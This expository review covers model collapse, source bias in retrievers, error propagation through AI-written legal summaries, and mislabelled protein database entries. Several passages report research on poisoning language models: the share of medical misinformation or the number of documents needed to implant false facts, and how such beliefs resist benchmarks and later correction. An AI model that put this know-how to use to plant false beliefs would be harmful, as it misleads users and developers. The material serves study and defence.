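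Prediction error rose from one generation of models to the next when the researchers replaced the earlier data with new synthetic text. When they added the new text to the earlier data instead, error stayed the same or fell. Adding text also gives later models more to learn from, so the researchers ran a control in which the dataset grew just as quickly but contained only synthetic text. Error still rose, though more slowly. This suggests that keeping the original data matters, not just having more data. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset, not of human writing.

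Accumulation did not preserve everything in their other tests. Models that generated pictures of faces kept main features such as gender but lost details such as glasses, and their error still rose slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed a much simpler case, linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation fits the relationship and then produces new noisy data from it. Let *T* be the number of data points per generation, *d* the number of input variables and σ² the variance of the noise. The expected error of generation *n*, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is then:

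*replace: E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n*

*accumulate: E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)*

The first formula comes from earlier work by other researchers. The sum in the second never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645), so the error is never more than about 64 per cent above the first model's, however many generations follow.

For example, if σ² is 1, *d* is 10 and *T* is 111, the first fraction is 10/100, or 0.1. The table also includes the control with a growing but fully synthetic dataset, for which the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*.

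| Generation | Replace | Synthetic only, but growing | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.146 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 |

Accumulating data limits error because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. The tenth batch is a tenth of the data, so its noise shifts the fitted line a tenth as far as it would if the batch were the only data. Error is measured as the square of that shift, so the batch adds a hundredth as much error.

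The same analysis implies that accumulation limits the new errors that models add, but not the errors that were in the reference database at the start. Noise from the tenth batch enters the final model at a tenth of its strength, while noise from the original data enters at full strength in every generation. Each model learns the original mistakes and repeats them in its output, so adding more output never dilutes them.

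### Later work on collapse

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound from the accumulation result beyond linear regression. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. But it also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions where models collapse arbitrarily fast despite accumulation.

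*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, finding that models trained on a mix of real and synthetic data generally still collapse unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* counts a model as collapsed if it does worse than one trained on the same amount of purely real data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues required the error to grow without limit. A model whose error levels off at 1.6 times its original value has collapsed only by the first definition.

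Researchers also disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, collapse is unavoidable when model output entirely replaces real data, but argues that even 1 per cent real data makes a difference. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), current evidence suggests that small, fixed shares of real data do not prevent collapse, but that enough human data can. Both can be true if a little real data slows collapse without preventing it.

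Legal databases are closer to the accumulation case, since they still contain court opinions from the nineteenth century and add new ones every day. A developer could still recreate the replacement case by training only on summaries, which are shorter and take less compute to process. If a later model then wrote new summaries from the old ones, any condition that the first summary omitted would be permanently lost.

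### One falsehood repeated many times

A model can learn the false claim that the appeal court reversed in *Arden* without undergoing model collapse. Its writing can remain fluent and varied, and its other answers correct. Keeping more original text in the training data would prevent the gradual loss of rare material, but it would help with the *Arden* error only if the added text included the opinion or another source that stated the outcome correctly.

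A model trained on both true and false versions of a text may not prefer the true one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would assign a probability of 50 per cent to the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights assigned it 59 per cent, although smaller models showed no preference for it.

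When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution scored between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50 per cent to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, and concludes that the models had no real preference. The models did prefer the correct solution to one other false rule, so consistency does not always protect an error.

Krestnikov's results come from mathematical problems, which are very different from case law, but they are relevant to machine-written summaries because one program can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Krestnikov's models generally did not filter out that kind of error.

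A model may also find it harder to detect an error in a reliable source. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) argues that false statements tend to occur together, so a model can learn to doubt the rest of a document after one false statement. In a set of news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A single wrong headnote among hundreds of accurate ones would follow no other false statements, so the model would have no such reason to doubt it.

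### How little false text is enough?

Alber and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that a small share of false text in training data can harm a model. They simulated an attack on The Pile and found that replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The affected models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the harm.

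In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001 per cent is a million tokens. That is roughly 5,000 headnotes of 800 characters, at about 200 tokens each. The attack was also deliberate and concentrated on chosen medical topics. One mistaken headnote has far less influence, although thousands of summaries with the same systematic fault might not.

Other researchers have counted documents instead. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, on documents about 40 false facts. The model accepted the false facts 8 per cent of the time with one document per fact, 28 per cent with 100 and 32 per cent with 500. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), false facts typically took hold at 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Both experiments trained existing models on documents written for the purpose. In ordinary training, the same documents would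 be mixed with billions of others, many of which might state the truth.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on repeated false claims such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. When tested directly, the models chose the false answer 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose a capital in a guessing game, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched training on true statements.

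Asking a model a direct question can therefore exaggerate the practical effect of a false statement or miss it. Models answered some direct questions correctly but still made wrong choices in the game that depended on the same facts. Training a model on the truth afterwards corrected its answers about a fact but not the decisions that depended on it. A publisher that asked a chatbot about *Arden* and got the right answer could not be sure that the chatbot's advice to tenants was sound.

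Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used a claim that resembles a misstated holding. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts, which made up 1.76 per cent of its additional training text. Afterwards, 15 of its 36 answers included a claim of arson arrests, compared with three of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and one of 36 after neutral text. The model often repeated the arrest claim without the number. The share of false text was over a thousand times that in the medical study, so the experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned such an error, but not how often models will learn one.

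### What filtering and deduplication can remove

Developers clean their data before training, and the simplest tool is a filter for known bad phrases. Such a filter could remove every page that contains "vegetative electron microscopy", but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove articles explaining the mistake, including their own. A phrase filter would not help with *Arden*, because "reversed" is an ordinary word in a summary of an appeal.

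Filters that favour trustworthy sources remove a lot of spam and deliberate misinformation. They are also the most likely to let through an error in a law report, because they are designed to keep text from respected legal databases.

A developer could try to remove AI-written text instead. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse describe how it develops but give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. It also describes models that remain fluent while their output becomes less accurate, so poor writing is not a reliable sign of contamination. Because a detector would identify AI authorship rather than errors, even a perfect one would discard an accurate AI summary and keep a human editor's inaccurate one.

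Deduplication removes repeated copies, which should help because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. *Believe It or Not* suggests that it matters most for plausible errors. With total training held constant, a smaller set of documents repeated many times implanted plausible false facts about as well as a large set of different ones. For one much less plausible claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief from 80 to 50 per cent. A wrong holding is usually plausible, so a few texts copied across many websites could be enough to teach it to a model, and removing the copies would weaken the effect.

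But deduplication compares wording. If five lawyers misstate *Arden* in their own words, a program that looks for matching text will keep all five misstatements. Given two nearly identical summaries, one with "reversed" and a corrected one with "affirmed", the program may discard either unless it has a way to identify the newer one.

Developers can also check a model's answers after training. Alber and colleagues compared medical statements with a structured database of known medical relationships and caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. About 80 per cent of the warnings were right, judging by their combined accuracy score. To check legal answers this way, a developer would need a reliable, machine-readable record of what each case decided and whether it is still good law. Citators are the closest existing resource, but they also contain mistakes.

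The more direct approach is to leave out the summaries and headnotes and train only on courts' opinions, as Vigier says Caseway did. This would keep out the false summary of *Arden* and lose little, since the opinion contains everything the summary does. It would not keep out the Georgia order with the two invented cases, because a judge had signed it.

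## What happens when AI systems retrieve AI-written text

Leaving summaries out of a model's training data does not stop an AI research tool from retrieving them. If a database adds the wrong summary of *Arden v. Pell* in the morning, a tenant using the tool could read that afternoon that the appeal court reversed. If the error were in training data instead, nobody would see it until the developer released a new model.

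Retrieval also gives a single document much more weight than training does, because a model answering from retrieved text may read only ten passages, and a false summary can be at the top. Correcting that summary doesn't change answers that people have already pasted into briefs, memos and web pages. If a search tool later fetches one of those pages, a model can repeat the error without being retrained.

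Most of the relevant experiments used web pages, Wikipedia or scientific abstracts. Their findings help explain how retrieval works, but need some adapting before they apply to case law.

### The discovery of source bias

Source bias is a search system's tendency to rank AI-written text above human text that says the same thing. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) named it in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages, then put the originals and the rewrites in the same collection and searched it.

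The tests covered two kinds of search program. A keyword program such as BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words. A neural retriever turns the query and each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This lets it match "landlord" with "lessor", which a plain keyword search cannot do. Some systems add a re-ranker, a slower program that re-sorts the top results.

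The table shows how often each program put a relevant abstract first, by who wrote it.

| Search program | Human original first | AI rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever (neural) | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| BM25 with the monoT5 re-ranker | 19.7% | 39.7% |

To check whether the rewrites were simply better, Dai and colleagues showed people 50 pairs from each collection without saying which text was which. By majority vote, the judges rated the two versions equally relevant in every pair of abstracts and in 98 per cent of the Wikipedia pairs. The judges were the researchers and their colleagues, and a hundred pairs is a small sample, but the programs also did about equally well when a collection contained only one kind of text.

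BM25's lean towards human text disappeared when ChatGPT wrote the rewrites. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest that this was because keyword programs favour whichever text shares the query's vocabulary. The programs ranked human text higher when people wrote the queries and AI text higher when GPT-4 rephrased them. Keyword search is therefore not a dependable safeguard for AI research tools, many of which use a model to write the query.

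### Predictable text or biased training?

Researchers disagree about why neural retrievers rank AI text higher. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, attribute it to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. AI text tends to have low perplexity. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and the neural retriever ANCE gave that text higher scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections tested.

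That correlation uses averages for whole groups of documents, which can hide large differences between individual documents. Wang and colleagues also estimated the causal effect of perplexity for 18 combinations of retriever and collection. Only ten estimates were negative and statistically significant, and two were positive. They assumed that AI authorship affects a document's score only through perplexity. If AI rewrites also use more specific words, for example, the estimated effect of perplexity would wrongly include the effect of those words.

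Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, looked at the retrievers' training instead. Developers usually finish a retriever by training it on questions that people have matched with relevant passages, most often from the public dataset MS MARCO. Before this step, Contriever put the human abstract first for 27.7 per cent of queries and the AI rewrite first for 22.7 per cent. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0 and 31.0 per cent. This is good evidence that training matters, because they compared the same model before and after. However, one of the four models they followed still ranked human text slightly higher on the Wikipedia questions.

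They also tested perplexity directly on pairs of human and AI texts. If perplexity explained the bias, the more predictable text should usually score higher. When Contriever scored the abstracts, this happened in only 42.2 per cent of pairs before the MS MARCO training and 46.1 per cent after, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

If a legal publisher trains a retriever on its own material, the choice of material affects how the retriever ranks human and AI text. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written Wikipedia passages, it ranked the human version first for 41.7 per cent of queries and the AI version first for 14.6 per cent. When they trained it on AI rewrites of those passages, the figures were 22.1 per cent for the human version and 36.7 per cent for the AI version. A publisher that trained a retriever on its AI summaries could easily end up with one that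 ranks those summaries above the opinions.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* that the passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable and use slightly more specific words than the rest, and that AI text differs from human text in the same ways. A retriever can learn to favour those features whether or not a passage answers the question. Perplexity alone explains little, since its correlation with the scores of individual documents was never stronger than −0.033.

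Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five with this kind of training leaned towards AI text on every collection, although some of the differences could be due to chance. General-purpose embedding models, which many developers now use, varied widely. GTE leaned towards AI text on 13 collections, while BCE leaned towards human text on 12. Huang and colleagues call the training a plausible contributor to source bias rather than its sole cause, which seems right. A publisher therefore has reason to test the particular retriever it uses.

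They also found a fairly cheap way to reduce the bias. Subtracting the embedding of a human text from that of its AI rewrite gives a direction, and this direction is similar across collections. If *n* is the average direction, scaled to length 1, and *v* is a document's embedding, the search system can replace *v* with:

*v′ = v − (v · n) n*

One correction removes only the part of the embedding that lies along the direction separating AI-written from human-written text. In five retrievers, it left between 10 and 67 per cent of the original bias. Changing the training examples also reduced the bias, but it made the retrievers worse at finding relevant documents.

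### Why a summary can outrank its opinion

These experiments compared texts of similar length and content. A summary and an opinion differ much more in both, and the summary may have an advantage in retrieval whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, studied three strong neural retrievers and found that they favour some documents regardless of the query. The passages labelled relevant in the training datasets tend to be "comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics". Annotators often never looked at niche, fragmentary or very technical text, and the retrievers learned to rank such text lower even when it is relevant. The gap remained between Wikipedia paragraphs matched on length and other features. It was considerably smaller for BM25.

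In a simple experiment, researchers added the meaningless string "[X]" to 90 per cent of the relevant documents in a training set and 10 per cent of the others. Retrievers trained on this data had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the string.

Court opinions are long, so a retrieval system usually cuts them into passages. A passage from the middle of *Arden* might begin "for the reasons given above, that submission fails", without naming the landlord or mentioning a deposit. The summary names the parties, the issue and the outcome in one paragraph. It would probably rank higher than the passage, and so would a headnote by a careful human editor. Valentini and colleagues did not test legal texts, but their result suggests that correcting for AI authorship would not be enough to rank the opinion first.

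### A pool of web pages that fills with AI articles

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim of the South Korean search company NAVER tested how answers change as AI text accumulates. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 articles per question by combining material from those pages.

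The researchers added one article per question in each of 20 rounds, which raised the share of AI text in the pool from zero to two thirds. In each round, either BM25 or a ranker based on GPT-5-nano chose the top ten documents, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked the answer against the one in the dataset.

| AI share of pool | AI share of top ten (BM25) | AI share of top ten (AI ranker) | Correct answers (BM25) | Correct answers (AI ranker) |
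|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

By the end, about 80 per cent of the top results were AI-written, while the accuracy of the answers had barely changed. The paper describes the AI ranker's share of AI text as consistently higher than BM25's, but in the table the AI ranker's share ends slightly lower. The paper also describes accuracy as stable or slightly better, but BM25's accuracy ends half a point below where it started.

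The 80 per cent figure is only modestly above chance. Two thirds of the pool was AI-written, so ten documents picked at random would include 6.7 AI articles on average, and the rankers picked about eight. The effect was larger halfway through, when random picking would have given five and the rankers picked about seven or eight.

The AI articles also had two advantages that ordinary AI text may lack. Yu and colleagues told the model to act as a search-optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords from the original pages. The articles were more accurate than the web pages, with 66.8 per cent judged correct against 51.7 per cent. If the top results were typical of the pool, the share of correct material the model read rose from about 52 to 64 per cent, which would help explain why the answers did not get worse.

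The main loss was the independence of the sources. A reader might take agreement among eight articles as strong confirmation, even though all eight recombine the same ten web pages. If one of those pages had misreported *Arden*, several of the articles could repeat the mistake, and this would barely change the average accuracy on a test of 1,000 questions.

### Deliberately false articles

In a second test, Yu and colleagues had a model write engaging articles and then replace facts in them with plausible false ones. Only 38.4 per cent of these articles were judged correct. Their share of BM25's top ten fell from 24 per cent when they were half of the pool to 19 per cent when they were two thirds of it. They made up only 0.09 per cent of the AI ranker's top ten.

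BM25 ranked the false articles well below the real pages, although Yu and colleagues describe its result as a critical vulnerability. Random picking would have filled 67 per cent of the top ten with false articles. Under BM25, only 0.5 per cent of the answering model's citations were to false articles. Accuracy fell from 68.2 to 65.6 per cent with BM25, and from 68.4 to 67.9 per cent with the AI ranker. With 1,000 questions, chance could explain some of even the larger drop.

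The test doesn't establish that AI rankers can recognise falsehoods. Unlike the earlier articles, the false ones were written without access to the original web pages, so they may have ranked poorly because they were less relevant to the question. The rankers could also compare them with ten real pages, and had probably learned many of the answers in training. A model reading about *Arden*, an obscure case, would have neither advantage. The false summary would also have been written from the opinion, so it would be highly relevant and wrong in only one word.

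### When a model reads its own articles

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied a tighter loop, in which a model retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. They work for Graphite Growth, a marketing firm with a tool for tracking prompts to AI systems. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject, since companies that want chatbots to recommend them are natural customers for such research. However, the paper reports its methods in detail and includes a useful control.

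Each simulation began with a question and the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it. The model answered the question ten times from those pages. It then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which became sources for the next round. Druck and Smith used three designs. In the first, new articles replaced all the sources after every round. In the second, one article replaced one original page per round. In the third, the originals stayed in a growing pool and a search system chose what the model read.

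A simulation counted as collapsed if the ten answers in its final round were essentially the same. For questions comparing products, people or places, all ten had to name exactly the same ones. For more general questions, another AI model had to classify every sampled pair of answers as paraphrases.

| Design | Simulations | Collapsed at the end | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all sources | 158 | 141 | 89% |
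| Replace one per round | 368 | 321 | 87% |
| Add to a pool and search it | 1,002 | 754 | 75% |
| Total | 1,528 | 1,216 | 79.6% |

About 8 per cent of the simulations already met this definition in the first round, before the model had read any of its own articles. In the control, where no such articles entered the sources, the answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all showed the effect.

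One example query was for the best current Twitch streamers. The answers initially gave different lists, but by the fifth round they all named the same people. The streamer xQc had gone from appearing in half of the answers to all of them, and Ninja, who had often appeared, was no longer named. Each repeat of the simulation ended with a different set of streamers, so the model was not simply settling on the best-supported answer.

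Among 101 comparison questions, about 3 per cent had collapsed at the start. Replacing one original page with a self-written article raised the figure to 22.8 per cent, and replacing every page raised it only a little further, to 28.7 per cent.

The model cited 38.9 per cent of its own articles, compared with 9.4 per cent of AI-written web pages and 7.4 per cent of human-written ones, partly because its articles answered the question more directly. When Druck and Smith compared only sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38.2 per cent of its own articles and 13.3 per cent of the others. Once they accounted for quality, AI authorship by itself made no difference. The model's preference for its own articles is separate from source bias, which concerns how a search system ranks text before the model reads it. Druck and Smith can't yet tell whether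 the model favours its own style or agrees with its own conclusions.

The study excluded factual questions with one correct answer, on the grounds that the answers to those should be identical. It therefore shows a loss of variety but does not measure whether answers become false. New human writing would probably slow the collapse on the real web, but the simulations added none.

### From the open web to a case-law database

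Unlike these simulations, a curated database such as CanLII or Lexis does not automatically add users' chatbot answers to its collection, which is an important protection. An answer would have to get into something the database collects, such as a court order, as happened in the Georgia divorce case.

AI summaries enter such databases in bulk, but they usually describe opinions rather than earlier AI answers. If a publisher regenerates its summaries from the opinions every year, this year's mistakes do not feed into next year's summaries, but they do if it saves money by having a model shorten or translate the old ones. Keeping the primary text is useful in the same way that keeping original data helps prevent model collapse, but only if the program reads it.

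Suppose a legal database holds one AI-written summary for each opinion, and a tenant's question matches 20 relevant cases. If search consistently ranks summaries above opinions and passes the top ten results to the model, all ten could be summaries. A lawyer could still open every opinion in the database, but the model would have answered without receiving any of them.

Collapse seems more likely in a law firm's own document system than in a public database. Lawyers may ask an AI tool which cases support double recovery, save the resulting memo, and let the tool search saved memos later. This setup resembles Druck and Smith's third design, and the question has many acceptable answers, like a question about the best streamers. Within a year or two, every memo might cite the same five cases. Even if all five were good law, the firm might never notice a sixth that suited its client better. Nobody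 seems to have tested this, but a firm could reduce the risk by keeping AI-written memos out of the tool's search.

The false summary of *Arden* is a different problem, because whether the appeal court affirmed has one right answer. For this kind of error, the design of the retrieval system matters more than the amount of AI text in the database.

### Three ways to retrieve *Arden*

A developer can have the system search opinions, search summaries, or search summaries and then fetch the opinions they describe. In the example, the stored summary has "reversed" where the opinion has "affirmed".

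| Design | Text the system searches | Text the model reads | Likely answer on *Arden* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | Passages of the opinion | Passages of the opinion | Affirmed, if the system finds the right passage |
| Summaries only | The summary | The summary | Reversed |
| Summaries that point to opinions | The summary | The opinion | Affirmed, if the summary leads to the case |

Searching only opinions keeps the false summary out, but the system may not find the case. A keyword search in French would miss an English opinion, and a neural retriever may rank a technical passage too low. The model can also mistake the landlord's argument for the judge's ruling, as one of the commercial tools in the Stanford test seems to have done with another case.

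Searching only summaries takes less computing because they are short, and it may find more relevant cases. *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025) describes a system built around structured AI summaries, which legal experts assessed by hand. Such checking is sensible but hard to do for hundreds of thousands of cases. If reviewers miss a false summary, the model has no way to detect the error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a review of research on automatic summaries, warns that omissions and distortions at this stage "propagate silently to the generation stage".

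The third design uses the summary only to find the opinion. The system matches the tenant's question to the summary of *Arden*, discards the summary, and gives the model the opinion. The word "reversed" might still make a search for decisions that upheld double recovery rank *Arden* too low, and a condition missing from the summary could keep the case out of other searches. But the model no longer sees the summary, so it can't copy a mistake from it into the answer.

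The closest experiment is in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025), which tested adding a short summary of the whole document to each passage before indexing it. In one example, a search about a company's confidentiality agreement returned the heading of another company's agreement because such documents look similar. With a 150-character summary added, the system found the right agreement and a relevant clause. The summaries made the system retrieve text from the wrong document less often, and generic summaries worked better than those written to legal experts' instructions.

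This supports using summaries to find documents, but the example involves contracts, and the researchers did not test false summaries. It also leaves the developer to decide whether the model receives the attached summary along with the passage. If it does, it might get the word "reversed" next to a passage about the written-reasons rule that never mentions the outcome, and give the same wrong answer as it would from the summary alone. It is safer to remove the summary after the search and always include the part of the opinion that states the result.

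Some systems check their AI-written pages before using them. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes one that compiles source documents into a linked wiki, which it then searches. Ordinary code looks for broken links and missing sections, while a language model compares the pages with their sources to find unsupported facts and contradictions. The system also records the cause of each error, such as generalising too far from a passage, to avoid repeating it in the next batch. A legal publisher could do the same, although AI checkers can miss even errors as serious as a reversed outcome.

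No published experiment seems to compare all three designs on case law with known errors in the summaries, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take 500 decisions with accurate summaries, reverse the outcome in 50 of the summaries, and remove a key condition from another 50. They would then put the same questions to each design and count how often it found the case, how often it answered correctly, and how often its answer contained a planted error. Including a version that searches opinions and summaries together would show how often the summary displaces the opinion, which is probably the most useful thing for a publisher to know before adding summaries to its index.

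## Rules for machine-made entries in protein databases and Wikipedia

Publishers can store machine-written text separately from the rest of a collection or refuse it. Protein databases have kept it separate for about thirty years. English Wikipedia's editors banned most AI-written text from articles in March 2026.

The choice depends partly on who adds the text. UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences and functions, runs its own annotation programs, so its staff can easily tell which entries a program wrote. Volunteers write Wikipedia's text, so editors enforcing a ban have to work out whether someone used AI.

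### How one protein gets another's label

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which databases store as a string of letters. Learning what a protein does takes laboratory work, and *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) notes that scientists have done this for only a tiny fraction of known sequences. For most of the others, a program looks for a similar sequence that is already labeled and copies its label. This often works because similar sequences tend to share an ancestor and a function.

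Some closely related enzymes catalyse different reactions, so a description copied from one protein to a similar one may be wrong, and the risk grows when programs copy from copies. Suppose a laboratory has tested protein A. Protein B has the same amino acid as A at 70 per cent of positions, and protein C matches B equally well. C may then match A at only about half of the positions (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, ignoring chance matches), and a fourth protein in the chain at about a third. A program that compares each protein only with the one before it will not detect this decline, because every pair it compares matches at 70 per cent.

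If one in ten steps copied the label to a protein with a different function, the label would still be correct after five steps only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A wrong label on protein B also spreads to every protein that gets its label from B, even if all the later matches are excellent.

### Checking 7,255 labels

Schnoes and colleagues tested labels from four databases against 37 well-studied enzyme families from six superfamilies, which are larger groups of related enzymes. Each sequence had to match the known patterns of both its superfamily and its family, contain the amino acids required for the reaction, and resemble the family closely enough to pass a set threshold. If a sequence failed any of these tests, they counted its label as wrong.

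Programs produced most of the labels in three of the databases: GenBank NR, a large American archive; TrEMBL, now the unreviewed part of UniProt; and KEGG, which covers metabolic pathways. The table shows the average share of wrong labels in three of the superfamilies.

| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |

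In another superfamily, the average was above 60 per cent. Experts review the fourth database, Swiss-Prot, by hand. Its average was at or very near zero in four of the six superfamilies and 4 per cent for the terpene cyclases.

Schnoes and colleagues judged 1,155 labels in GenBank NR and Swiss-Prot to be wrong. These judgements were fairly reliable. Published experiments contradicted only six of them, and when other scientists later tested 27 of the sequences in the laboratory, the results agreed with the Schnoes team's classification in 26 cases.

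The error rates don't apply to proteins in general, because the study covered superfamilies where related enzymes do different things, which makes copying annotations between them unusually risky. Besides human review, Swiss-Prot had the advantage that its curators concentrate on the proteins scientists know most about. Even with that review, Swiss-Prot listed one soybean protein as the enzyme glyoxalase I, although a laboratory had shown that it was a different enzyme.

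About 85 per cent of the wrong labels in GenBank NR were more specific than the evidence allowed. Schnoes and colleagues suggested naming only the superfamily when nothing supports a narrower label. This would prevent many errors, but biologists would learn less from each entry.

### Evidence that the errors were copies

One protein in GenBank NR had the label "mandelate racemase", but its sequence indicated that it was a fuconate dehydratase. Eleven very similar sequences had the same wrong label. This label probably gave biologists false information, unlike the copied misspelling "Putaitve".

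Wrong labels also became more common, rising from almost none of the sequences submitted from these families in 1993 to about 40 per cent of those submitted in 2005. When Schnoes and colleagues mapped similar sequences year by year, they saw clusters of identical errors form around proteins with early wrong labels. Copying is a likely explanation, but newer sequences may also have come from less familiar organisms, whose proteins are harder to label. The records don't include the source of each label, so the researchers could not trace individual copies.

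When the researchers later rechecked 111 of the wrong entries in GenBank NR, three had been corrected, one no longer listed a function, and 107 were unchanged. GenBank NR preserves what scientists submitted, and the labels belong to the submitters, so its staff usually cannot correct them. Such long-lived errors could have a high *r*, the average number of further copies per error, though the study did not estimate *r*.

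A more recent study suggests that the problem persisted after 2005. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* describes laboratory tests of 122 sequences from a single class of enzymes and concludes that at least 78 per cent of the sequences in the class might be mislabelled. This figure is less certain than the laboratory results because it extends them to untested sequences on the basis of similarity.

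### UniProt's reviewed and unreviewed entries

Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL were separate databases until 2003, when they became the reviewed and unreviewed parts of UniProt, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. An expert evaluates the information in each reviewed entry, while programs annotate the unreviewed ones (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*).

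One of these programs, UniRule, sorts proteins into families and applies experimentally verified annotations to the unstudied members. Because the labels come from experiments, this is much safer than a chain of copies in which each protein takes its label from the nearest labelled neighbour. A wrong rule can still mislabel thousands of entries at once, but fixing the rule and rerunning it should correct them all.

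UniProt also records the evidence for individual statements. According to *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration*, users can trace each piece of information to a publication, a transfer rule or an algorithm. In an entry reproduced in the dataset *bioreason pro v2*, the description of a chemical reaction carries the code ECO:0000269, for experimental evidence, and the number of the relevant paper. If that paper turned out to be wrong, a program could find every statement that cites it.

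These codes are more useful to software than words such as "likely" and "hypothetical", which people use inconsistently. But a code only describes the kind of evidence, so a statement can have the correct code and still be wrong because a curator misread the paper.

Swiss-Prot's reviewed entries can describe proteins that no laboratory has tested. In the release of 4 November 2026, UniProt (2026) classes 66.9 per cent of Swiss-Prot's entries as "inferred from homology", meaning that the evidence for the protein's existence is its similarity to other proteins. Only 21.2 per cent have direct evidence at the protein level.

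### Where AI-written labels go

By 2024 UniProt had used ProtNLM, a Google language model, to name more than 28 million proteins previously labeled "uncharacterized", which made up more than a tenth of the database. A specific name is more helpful than the old label but also more likely to mislead, because it can be wrong. The names are hard to check because, as a curator says in EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*, very little is known about many of these proteins.

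InterPro, a related database that sorts proteins into families, uses AI to write prose. Blum, Andreeva and colleagues (2024) report in *InterPro* that the database had 3,887 entries with AI-generated annotations. For many families, its staff gave OpenAI's GPT-4 information from Swiss-Prot and asked it to summarize what each family does. InterPro marks the names and descriptions "AI", warns that nobody has reviewed them, and lets curators approve or correct them later.

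The model could also draw on its training data. A reader can compare a description with the Swiss-Prot entries it was based on, but if a statement isn't in those entries, nobody can tell where it came from.

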